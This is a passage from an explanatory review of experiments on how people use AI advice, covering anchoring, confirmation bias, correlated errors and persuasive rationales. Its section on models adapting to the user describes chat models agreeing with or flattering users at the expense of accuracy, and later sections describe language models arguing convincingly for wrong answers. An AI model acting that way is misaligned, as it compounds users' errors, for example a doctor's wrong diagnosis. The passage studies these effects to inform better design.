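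*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each showed any of 33 findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessments beside the X-ray from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing the assessments, and could then revise it.

The radiologists who saw the AI's output before answering agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. The gap is small partly because most findings are absent from most X-rays, which leaves little to disagree about. When the AI flagged a finding as present, 71% of the first group's answers and 65% of the second's matched it.

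The flags provide the study's best evidence of anchoring. The screen showed the AI's confidence in every finding as a percentage, and a red triangle flagged those at 60% or higher. The triangle gave no extra information to a radiologist who knew this rule. But at the threshold, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's output before answering, compared with 11 points among those who answered first. Those who answered first revised so few answers that much of their jump may have existed before they saw any triangles, perhaps because the fitted curve is too simple. The difference of 13 points is therefore a safer estimate of the triangle's effect than the full 24.

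The pull toward the AI's advice was weaker for flagged findings that needed immediate care, where a mistake would have mattered most. The two groups agreed with the AI on 67% and 65% of these findings, compared with 76% and 65% of less urgent ones. Fogliato and colleagues chose this breakdown after seeing the main results, so the difference needs to be tested in a new study.

The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Even where they disagreed with the AI, they changed only about 5% of their answers. Answering first protected them from the AI's mistakes mainly because they then ignored it, although it was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%). They may have anchored on their own answers or not wanted to reopen work they had just finished. They got little from the tool and rated it useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other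 group.

On the findings where Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to agree most about the truth, the trade-off looks like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI shown first | 96% | 62% |
| Accuracy, own answer first | 94% | 66% |

Seeing the AI's advice first raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, showing the advice first improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. For an AI that is right 94% of the time, the gain is 1.6 points. These figures are rough because, with only 19 radiologists, the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

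The order made no visible difference to bias. Radiologists in both groups reported 14% of possible findings as present, while the AI flagged 11% and the majority of an expert panel judged only 7% to be present. The radiologists and the AI both reported too many findings, and although the AI was less biased, its advice didn't bring the first group's rate below the second's. Using a majority vote as the standard of truth exaggerates the bias somewhat. When one radiologist in four reports a faint finding, the vote records it as absent, and all those who reported it count as wrong.

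Earlier studies of people without professional training gave mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues report that Green and Chen found a marginal gain in accuracy when people made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and that an experiment by Fogliato and two co-authors detected neither anchoring nor a difference in accuracy.

### Interfaces that force a first answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways to make people think before they accept advice, including having them answer before they see it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements with an explanation, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

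Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, and some versions added a note when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to get it. Another group had no AI.

| Picking the right ingredient | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
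| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people accepted its ingredient 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. Some of them would have made the same mistake alone, but the suggestions still did harm. Even with a forcing design, people were right on 27% of these meals, compared with 49% for the group that had no AI.

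Overall accuracy was nearly the same with and without forcing, so the forcing designs must have lowered accuracy on the meals the AI got right. The averages imply that people picked the right ingredient for about 72% of those meals when they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals the AI got wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. If those differences stayed the same for a more accurate AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than roughly 80% of the time.

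Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing designs, including the one that asks for a first answer. The benefit may therefore come from any interruption, though the groups may have been too small to detect a difference. The gains also depended on the person. Among people who enjoy demanding thought, the share of fully correct answers, including the replacement, rose from 2% to 11% on the meals the AI got wrong. For other people, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been due to chance, though both groups got better at picking the ingredient to replace.

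Answering before seeing the advice affects bias mostly by lowering the weight people give the advice. This limits compounding from a tool that is more biased than the person, but it also prevents much of the cancellation that an oppositely biased tool could provide. In the dengue example, the person overcounts by 7 and the outbreak tool by 15. If answering first lowers the weight on the tool from 0.5 to 0.2, the joint overcount falls from 11 to 8.6. With the tool that undercounts by 4, the same change raises the joint overcount from 1.5 to 4.8.

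### Advice from language models

Professionals sometimes use advice that comes second. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians diagnosed cases using a version of GPT customised for collaboration as either a first or a second opinion. Those who got the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians who used conventional resources, and those who got it second scored 6.8 points higher. The difference of about 3 points between the two orders was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), so the trial doesn't establish that either is better.

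The clinicians who answered first still benefited, unlike the veterinary radiologists, possibly because the system combined their input with its own and added critiques. A written critique gives the clinician something to answer, whereas a radiologist with 33 findings to check can easily skip a red triangle. Testing this explanation would require giving the same advice with and without the critique, which the trial didn't do.

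Written advice can also leave behaviour unchanged even when people find it convincing. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without advice. The chatbot stated its opinion more often than the human adviser, and participants rated it as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but donations did not differ across the three conditions. People may have firmer views on giving than on how many tumour cells are in an image, and shifts in opposite directions could also have cancelled out in the average.

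### First impressions and fixed adjustments

The first few suggestions can also shape how people treat later ones. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person judged ten suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first three were all correct for half of the people and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven suggestions, four of them wrong.

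The first three suggestions had no significant effect on how accurately people judged the other seven, how many wrong ones they accepted or how many correct ones they rejected. The study had enough participants to detect a large effect. But people could check every suggestion against the table on the screen, so they didn't have to rely on the AI's reputation. A run of good or bad advice may matter more to someone who can't check it, such as a person estimating the direction of moving dots. People may also have missed some of the early errors. They caught 82% of misspelt figures, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot.

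People's attitudes before the task predicted more than the early suggestions did. Those with a favourable view of AI and automation accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes a week earlier for fewer than half of the participants. They also didn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the link.

People also rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the right figure after rejecting one. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who could reject without supplying a figure. That difference disappeared in the regression analysis. The drop in rejections makes it plausible that the radiologists were also avoiding extra work. People may keep whatever answer is already on the screen, whether it is the AI's or their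 own, because changing it is more work.

A different problem arises when people adjust an AI's predictions by habit. AI models tend to be less reliable on cases unlike their training data, called outliers, so people should adjust those predictions more. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues found that people who saw both ordinary cases and outliers adjusted the two too similarly. Their predictions were 143% to 176% further from the optimum than those of people who saw only one kind of case.

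Suppose a shop's model forecasts sales 2 too low on ordinary days and 10 too low on public holidays. A manager who adds 6 to every forecast will be 4 too high on ordinary days and 4 too low on holidays. If the two kinds of day were equally common, the manager would have no bias on average but would still be biased on each kind of day. Sticking too close to the advice explains only the holiday errors, because on ordinary days the manager moves too far from it.

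As a remedy, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested a warning that appears when a case is an outlier. Unlike Vicente and Matute's warnings about the risk of AI error, it shows people which cases to adjust more. In a second experiment, the warning reduced people's distance from the optimum by 35%. An endorsement that marked ordinary cases reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. If the combined reduction applied to the first experiment, people who saw a mixture of cases would still be 24% to 41% further from the optimum than people who saw only one kind.

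People can also anchor on a number that isn't advice. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) had 400 people search for the best setting of two dials among 576 combinations, twice alone and then twice with an AI that controlled one dial. Half saw the best achievable score on the screen. The scores were gains to increase for half of the people and losses to reduce for the other half.

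Both the displayed score and the wording in terms of gains or losses affected how people worked with the AI. Some people, particularly those who faced losses, trusted it too much and got worse results. The displayed score was true, and people could use it to see when further searching was pointless, so it may have been sensible to respond to it. People had no such reason to act differently when the same points were described as losses, so the experiment is better evidence about framing than about anchoring.

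## Experiments on advice that agrees with the user

People may accept advice more readily when it matches what they already think. A chat model may also adjust its answer to fit an opinion the user has stated. In either case, a doctor who leans towards dengue ends up thinking the evidence supports dengue more strongly than it does.

### Police officers, psychologists and stereotypes

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *'Just like I thought'*, gave 124 Dutch police officers short descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to help close off the area by going to one of two locations, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which location would fit police intuition. For example, people who rob cash machines usually flee by motorway in fast cars, so a location near the motorway fitted that intuition.

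The officers rated their trust in each recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Fitted police intuition | Went against it |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.26 | 4.73 |
| Short explanation | 5.25 | 4.98 |

On average, officers trusted a recommendation about 0.38 points more when it matched their intuition (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Adding an explanation had no significant effect.

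Police officers in the study by Selten and colleagues trusted recommendations more when they matched the officers' intuition, but even recommendations that went against it scored well above the scale's midpoint of 4. The study's conclusion that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought is therefore too strong. Part of the gap may also reflect differences in officers' general trust in technology. The gap was largest among officers who got no explanation, and in that group, those whose recommendation matched their intuition also trusted technology more in general, by a little under 0.6 points. Selten and colleagues point out that the matching advice may itself have raised that general trust.

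It is harder to tell whether the extra trust changed what officers did. Each additional point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, so a gap of 0.38 points would be associated with only about 10% higher odds. Also, an officer who goes to the motorway after the AI recommends it may have ignored the AI completely. The experiment included a group that got no recommendation, which could have shown how often officers choose each location unaided. But Selten and colleagues left that group out of the analysis because they didn't need it to test their registered hypotheses.

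Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found a similar pattern among mental health professionals and psychology students who assessed fictitious patients with a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted its recommendations more when these matched their own first diagnosis. Acceptance is a weak measure here too, since participants could accept matching advice just by keeping their own answer. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that contradicted them. This was reasonable if they really were more expert, because a better judge should give the same advice less weight.

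Two mistakes could produce these results. Health Education England's guide for clinicians, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, calls them confirmation bias, which is accepting AI output uncritically because it fits one's intuition, and rejection bias, which is dismissing output without proper thought because it doesn't. Confirmation bias leaves errors shared by the person and the AI unchecked, while rejection bias keeps their opposite biases from cancelling. Finding that people trust advice more when it agrees with them doesn't show which mistake they made, or whether they made either.

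People can also be more inclined to follow advice that matches a stereotype. In experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, which Selten and colleagues discuss, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. They showed no automation bias, as they didn't follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. But in the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

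The stereotype result comes from one experiment, so it is less secure than the lack of automation bias, which appeared in both. If it holds, even an algorithm that treats groups equally could compound a prejudice. Suppose the algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for ten minority teachers and ten majority teachers, and officials accept eight of the predictions about the minority teachers but only four about the majority. The algorithm's equal errors then lead to twice as many wrong decisions against minority teachers. This is the selective weighting described in the section on arithmetic, with the weight here depending on whom the advice is about.

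### Pathologists under time pressure

Numerical estimates let researchers measure how far people move towards the advice. Rosbach and colleagues had pathology experts estimate tumour-cell percentages alone and, two weeks later, with an AI. They also tested whether the experts gave more weight to an AI that shared their error.

The researchers looked at cases where the expert was wrong both times. When the AI's estimate was within 15 percentage points of the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction, a regression gave a weight of 0.60 to the AI's estimate and 0.25 to the expert's own. When the two estimates were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The researchers interpret the difference as confirmation bias.

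But the two sets of cases differed in how the researchers selected them, as well as in distance. The researchers kept a nearby case only if the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, while they kept distant cases whichever way the AI erred. Selecting cases partly by their final answers can distort regression weights even when people treat all advice alike.

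A more direct measure is the distance the expert moved between the two estimates, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining between the second estimate and the AI's. It averaged 0.55 for nearby advice and 0.49 for distant advice. An expert who ignored the AI could show a larger difference. Suppose an expert first estimates 40% and, two weeks later, is equally likely to say 30% or 50%, regardless of the AI's advice. The measure would average 0.53 if the AI's estimate were 45%, and 0.27 if it were 70%.

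The experts were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to theirs (3.87 versus 3.24 on a five-point scale). All of these final estimates were wrong by more than five percentage points, so the extra confidence was misplaced. But the experts couldn't know that, and agreement between two judges is often a good reason for confidence.

For half of the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown, after which they could still enter an answer. The researchers expected hurry to strengthen confirmation bias, but the link between closeness and agreement with the AI weakened. Across all images, the measure of movement averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The researchers suggest that hurried experts may defer to the AI whether or not it agrees with them, though they didn't compare the rise for close advice with the rise for distant advice. That could be true, but hurried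 estimates probably also scatter more, which raises this measure even for an expert who ignores the AI.

### When it is reasonable to trust agreement

None of these people were necessarily making a mistake, because someone who is usually right has good reason to think better of an adviser who agrees with them.

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of dengue at 80% and consults an unfamiliar tool that returns "dengue" or "not dengue". Half of such tools are right 90% of the time, and the other half do no better than a coin toss. If this tool returns "dengue", the chance that it is one of the accurate ones rises from 50% to 60%. If it returns "not dengue", the chance falls to 34%. A rational doctor would therefore rate the tool as more trustworthy after it agreed, as the police officers did.

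The doctor makes a mistake if they then use the new rating to weigh the same advice. Averaged over good and bad tools, an unfamiliar tool is right 70% of the time, so its answer should shift the odds by a factor of 7 to 3 toward the diagnosis it gives. The doctor's estimate of the chance of dengue should rise to 90% after "dengue" and fall to 63% after "not dengue". If the doctor marks the tool down for disagreeing and then discounts its answer because of the lower mark, the estimate falls only to 70%. If they mark it up for agreeing and then give its answer more weight, the estimate rises to 92%. In both cases, the doctor has counted their own opinion twice, first as evidence of dengue and then as a reason to trust or distrust the tool.

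We can tell the two doctors apart by their average belief after consulting the tool. Both should expect it to return "dengue" 62% of the time. Weighted by how likely each result is, the rational doctor's two possible beliefs average 80%, their starting belief, compared with 83% for the other doctor. A person is biased if they can expect, before seeing any advice, that consulting it will make them surer of their present view.

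Trust ratings can't show this distinction because both doctors trust advice more when it agrees with them. The experiment reported in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* can't show it either. Participants rated the credibility of health advice, all of it medically accurate, and gave 3.46 out of 5 to advice that matched common expectations and 3.12 to advice that didn't. They underrated good advice, but a reader who doesn't know the advice is accurate has some reason to doubt a surprising claim. Numerical estimates are even harder to judge because the pathologists may have discounted advice far from their own estimates simply as a likely outlier.

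The new rating can also legitimately carry over to the next patient. Over many cases, agreement can even substitute for knowing the right answers. People don't need this substitute when they learn the right answers. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got such feedback adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy after a few rounds. But many historical, personal and political questions never get a definite answer, so a user may have little besides agreement to judge a model by.

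Suppose a person is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated to a tool's, a tool that is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 74% of questions, and one that is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%. The person can work backwards from the rate of agreement:

tool's accuracy = (rate of agreement − person's error rate) / (1 − 2 × person's error rate)

The person has to be better than chance for this to work. If they are right only half the time, every tool will agree with them on half of the questions, however good it is.

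Correlated errors break the calculation. The table shows three tools that answer the same 100 questions, 20 of which the person gets wrong.

| Tool's errors | Tool right | Person's errors it would correct | Agrees with person | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the person's | 90 | 18 | 74 | 90% |
| Similar to the person's | 70 | 8 | 74 | 90% |
| Only where the person is right | 90 | 20 | 70 | 83% |

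The person can't distinguish the first two tools by how often each agrees with them, although one makes three times as many errors as the other. They would also prefer the second tool to the third, which is far more accurate and would correct all of their mistakes. The second tool isn't an extreme case, since its errors correlate with the person's at φ = 0.33, lower than the 0.41 between a person and a model in the oversight study described earlier.

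A person can reasonably trust a tool's agreement when they are usually right and the tool's errors are unrelated to theirs. But someone who is usually right may still not know whether the tool's errors are related to their own. If they choose among several tools by how often each agrees with them, they will tend to pick one that shares their bias.

### Advisers that make human mistakes

In a series of experiments with 901 participants, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022, *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*) tested how people respond to advisers whose errors correlate to different degrees with human errors. The tasks were to judge from a photograph whether someone was over 21, to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, and to predict whether a speed-dater wanted to see their date again.

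Grgić-Hlača and colleagues first had about 100 people per task answer 50 questions without advice, and used the answers to identify which questions people found hard. They then created artificial advisers by taking the correct answers and reversing some. One kind of adviser was wrong on the questions people most often got wrong, another on the questions people most often got right, and a third on random questions. All three kinds were equally accurate. In one version they matched the accuracy of a human majority vote (60% to 76%, depending on the task), and in another they were right 84% of the time.

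Participants answered each question, saw the advice and could then change their answer. For the first 25 questions, they learned whether they and the adviser had been right. For the other 25, they got no such feedback but won or lost ten cents per answer.

Participants rated the advisers with human-like errors as more accurate, useful and predictable than the others. They were wrong about the accuracy, even though they had just seen the correct answers to 25 questions. People may forgive an adviser for missing a question they found hard themselves, and remember when an adviser misses an obvious one.

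When an adviser contradicted them, participants were also more likely to change their answer if the adviser made human-like errors. This may have been sensible. Suppose a person is right on 64 of 100 questions and the adviser on 84. If the adviser's 16 errors are all errors the person also makes, it contradicts the person 20 times and is right every time. If its 16 errors all fall on questions the person gets right, it contradicts them 52 times and is right 36 times, or 69%. The person therefore has more reason to trust each contradiction from the human-like adviser, although the other adviser corrects 36 of their errors rather than 20.

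The advisers with the opposite errors had more influence overall because they disagreed with participants more often. They also raised participants' accuracy slightly more, according to an analysis that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe as exploratory. But participants fell further short of the best accuracy they could have reached with such an adviser. In the example, someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the adviser's would get all 100 questions right with this adviser, compared with 84 with the human-like one. To get all 100 right, they would have to accept the adviser's 36 corrections and reject its 16 mistakes.

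Given these results, human and model biases are less likely to cancel when people choose their own tools. An adviser that shares a person's errors seems more accurate than it is, while one that could correct those errors disagrees more often and seems less accurate.

### Models that adapt to the user

The artificial advisers gave the same answer whatever the participant thought, but a chat model's answer depends on what the user writes. Models also tend to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy. A sycophantic model's errors become correlated with the user's during the conversation, even if the two would have made unrelated errors separately.

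Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured how a user's message affects a model's bias. They gave eight models decision problems in two versions, one neutral and one worded to provoke a bias, such as anchoring or loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains). The difference between a model's two answers gave a bias score, with 0 for no bias and 1 for strong bias. Each model answered with no earlier message from the user, after a neutral message, and after a message that showed one of nine human biases. A language model wrote the messages, and a jury of three models checked 24,300 of the biased messages.

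| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 |

Compared with no message, a biased message raised the score in six of the eight models, and a neutral message raised it in seven. In six of those seven, the score was lower after the biased message than after the neutral one, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Most of the increase therefore came from having any conversation before the question, and the biased content usually reduced it. The increase after a biased message doesn't, on its own, show that users pass their biases on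 to models.

Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that training leads models to resist biases that users state openly. The planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long a task will take, was the only bias that user messages consistently increased in all eight models. The researchers think models don't resist it because people express it indirectly, for example by mentioning a short deadline as if it were normal. If this guess is right, the models' resistance would do little to help users, who seldom state their biases openly.

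A user message that showed one bias, such as loss aversion, didn't raise that bias in the model any more than it raised others. This doesn't rule out sycophancy, because the benchmark tests whether models pick up habits of thought. A model could adopt a user's conclusion, such as "I think it's dengue", without the habit that led to it. Weerasekara and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues in which models changed their answers when users disagreed.

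The results also leave the direction of the models' errors unclear. Weerasekara and colleagues compared the size of the scores and ignored their sign, so a model that went from 0.3 to −0.4 would count as more biased, even though its bias had reversed. They also define the score as a continuous ratio in the main text but as 0, 0.5 or 1 in the appendix. All eight models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

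### How a user's lean comes back as confirmation

An invented case shows how sycophancy could affect a person's decisions. A doctor sees 100 feverish patients and puts the chance of dengue at 80% for each, though only 50 of them have it. The doctor describes each patient to a chat model and asks whether the patient has dengue. When asked neutrally, the model answers "dengue" for 40 of the 50 patients who have it and 10 of the 50 who don't. The doctor knows these rates and so treats each answer as 4-to-1 evidence that it is correct.

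Now suppose the doctor adds "I suspect dengue" to every question. The model agrees more often, answering "dengue" for 48 of the patients who have it and 40 of those who don't. A "dengue" answer now favours dengue by only 1.2 to 1, but the doctor still treats it as 4 to 1.

| | Model returns "dengue" | Of those, have dengue | Doctor's average belief in dengue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | – | 80% |
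| Neutral question | 50 | 40 | 72% |
| "I suspect dengue" | 88 | 48 | 89% |

The true rate is 50%, so the doctor's initial estimate is 30 percentage points too high. Asking the model a neutral question cancels part of that error, reducing it to 22 points, while asking a leading question compounds it, raising it to 39. The only difference between the two cases is that the doctor reveals their opinion in the leading question.

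The extra confidence does no harm if the doctor would have treated all 100 patients for dengue anyway. It matters if the doctor orders a blood test whenever they are less than 90% sure. Without the model, they would test everyone. When the model answers "dengue", they become 94% sure and skip the test. This happens for 88 patients with the leading question, 40 of whom don't have dengue, and for 50 patients with the neutral question, ten of whom don't have it.

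Asking again makes the doctor's overconfidence worse. If the doctor writes that they are now almost certain, the model repeats "dengue", and the doctor counts this as further evidence at 4 to 1, their confidence reaches 98%. But the model's first answer added little information about the patient, and its second added none.

A doctor who knew how strongly the model tended to agree with them could avoid most of this. They would treat "dengue" as weak evidence and the rare "not dengue" as strong evidence, and their average belief would be 78%, slightly better than without the model. That is still worse than the 72% they would have reached by asking neutrally, because even a careful reader can't recover the information lost when the model's answer shifts toward the doctor's view.

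Sycophancy is also harder to detect than a fixed lean. A partisan model compounds the bias of users on its own side but can cancel the bias of users on the other. A sycophantic model would tell a doctor who suspects dengue that the patient has dengue, and a doctor who suspects influenza that the same patient has influenza. If equal numbers of doctors leaned each way, an auditor who checked only the model's average output could find no bias. To detect the sycophancy, the auditor would have to submit the same case with different opinions attached and compare the answers.

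### Advisers that disagree

An adviser that argues against the user is one possible remedy, but disagreement by itself isn't evidence. A model that answers "not dengue" whenever the doctor suspects dengue gives no more information about the patient than one that always agrees, so a rational doctor would ignore both.

The experiments give only modest support for building disagreement into advisers. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues built advisers to be wrong where people are right. These advisers disagreed with participants more, and participants' accuracy rose slightly more with them, but they disagreed because they had the right answers to hard questions. Byun and Wilder's contrarian prompt made a model's forecasts of survey experiments slightly more useful in a statistical combination, but the human forecasters never saw the model's forecasts. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people did talk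 to the models, and a model with opposing politics influenced them less consistently than a like-minded one.

A contrary adviser could still help by giving the user facts to check. The doctor may change their mind if the model's reply mentions that the patient hasn't travelled and that three people in the same house have a cold, but they learn nothing from an automatic "not dengue".

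## Experiments on persuasive explanations of wrong advice

A reply that mentions the patient's travel history gives the doctor something to check, but a language model can also argue convincingly for the wrong diagnosis. It might answer "dengue" and add that fever, headache and aching joints are typical of the disease. That is true, but these symptoms are also common in influenza. This supporting text is the rationale, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its recommendation.

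To find out whether a rationale makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, researchers have to present the same wrong advice with and without the rationale. They also have to do this with correct advice, because a rationale might make people accept more advice of both kinds. Suppose a doctor who sees a model's diagnoses without rationales accepts 70 of 100 correct ones and 50 of 100 wrong ones. If adding rationales raises those numbers to 80 and 60, the doctor has become more trusting but no better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones. If the doctor instead accepts 80 correct ones and 40 wrong ones, the rationales have helped the doctor tell them apart.

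If the model is usually right, a rationale that only persuades can still raise overall accuracy, and so can showing the model's advice first. Several of the experiments below used advice that was right only about half the time, so their overall accuracy figures are a poor guide to results with a more accurate model.

### The same answer with and without reasons

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, made this comparison with 308 people. They chose 12 factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered any given question correctly. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. Each participant answered eight questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta,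 which was right on four. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What people saw | Gave Theta's answer when it was right | Gave Theta's answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% |

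Without an explanation or sources, people followed Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because most people get these questions wrong, so Theta's wrong answers usually matched what they already believed and its right answers contradicted it. The explanations for wrong answers therefore strengthened mistakes that people were already inclined to make, while the explanations for right answers helped to correct them.

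An explanation raised agreement with Theta by about 9 percentage points when Theta was right and about 7 when it was wrong, averaged over the versions with and without sources. That fits Kim and colleagues' conclusion that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Among people who saw no sources, though, the rise for wrong answers was under 5 points, which could be due to chance.

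Explanations also made people less inclined to question a wrong answer. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of people who saw only its answer wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation. The explanation also raised confidence in the final answer from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. A doctor who becomes more confident in a wrong diagnosis is less likely to revisit it, even if the explanation didn't change the diagnosis.

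Explanations had a similar effect before chatbots were common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer. For logic questions, the explanation was a short written argument, and the researchers wrote arguments for wrong answers in the same style as those for right ones.

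On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On beer reviews, people were right 88% of the time with explanations and 89% without.

Book reviews were an exception, where explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could judge these particular reviews correctly on their own. Participants also learned the right answer after each review, so they may have seen the AI make obvious mistakes and stopped trusting it. But the AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 book reviews, eight of the beer reviews and seven of the 20 logic questions, so the difference between the tasks may come from the particular mistakes it made.

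Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a much larger harm, though their experiment can't show that the explanations caused it. Eighty people, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether claims written to fool readers were true. One group read a paragraph from ChatGPT that gave a verdict and the reasons for it. When the verdict was wrong, this group judged 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% for people who had no help. When the verdict was right, the group judged 87% correctly, compared with 61% for people who had no help.

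No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without the reasons, and the word "false" alone might have misled people just as often. The 14-point loss on wrong verdicts is therefore the combined effect of the verdict and the explanation. The explanation could have caused anywhere from none to most of that loss.

A rationale that makes people accept more of all advice works like a higher weight on advice. It can make compounding worse, and it can also turn a near-perfect cancellation into an error in the other direction. In the dengue example, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the joint overcount with the outbreak tool from 11 to 13.4. With the tool that undercounts by 4, the same increase moves the person's estimate from 1.5 too high to 1.8 too low.

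### Why a rationale might persuade

A person usually needs to know something about a subject to write a long, fluent explanation of it, so readers may treat length and fluency as signs of quality. But language models write fluently about both right and wrong answers.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of an explanation's length separately from the quality of the answer. In their second set of experiments, 179 people read explanations of answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models wrote explanations in all nine combinations of three lengths and three levels of stated certainty. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though those answers were no more likely to be right.

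For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the model's most likely answer before prompting it for an explanation. The explanation length they requested therefore couldn't affect whether the answer was right, so readers had no reason to treat length as evidence of correctness. This makes the experiment better evidence of a mistake by readers than a comparison of answers with and without reasons, because reasons can contain useful facts.

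A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which users normally don't see. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the stated certainty to that probability, so that "I'm not sure" appeared when the probability was low, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People also seem to respond to contradictions in an explanation, not only to its length and fluency. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of ChatGPT's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to a question about Brazil but gave the country's population as 213 million, roughly half of the continent's, which it gave as about 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 73% of the time when there was no explanation, 83% when the explanation didn't contradict itself, and 70% when it did. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so people may have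 accepted those three answers less often partly because the questions were easier.

Si and colleagues' participants also cited contradictions as a reason for rejecting wrong explanations, mentioning them in 41% of their comments on cases where they correctly overruled one. For example, ChatGPT called false the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated both facts in its explanation. Readers would have fewer chances to catch a model's mistakes this way if it contradicted itself less often.

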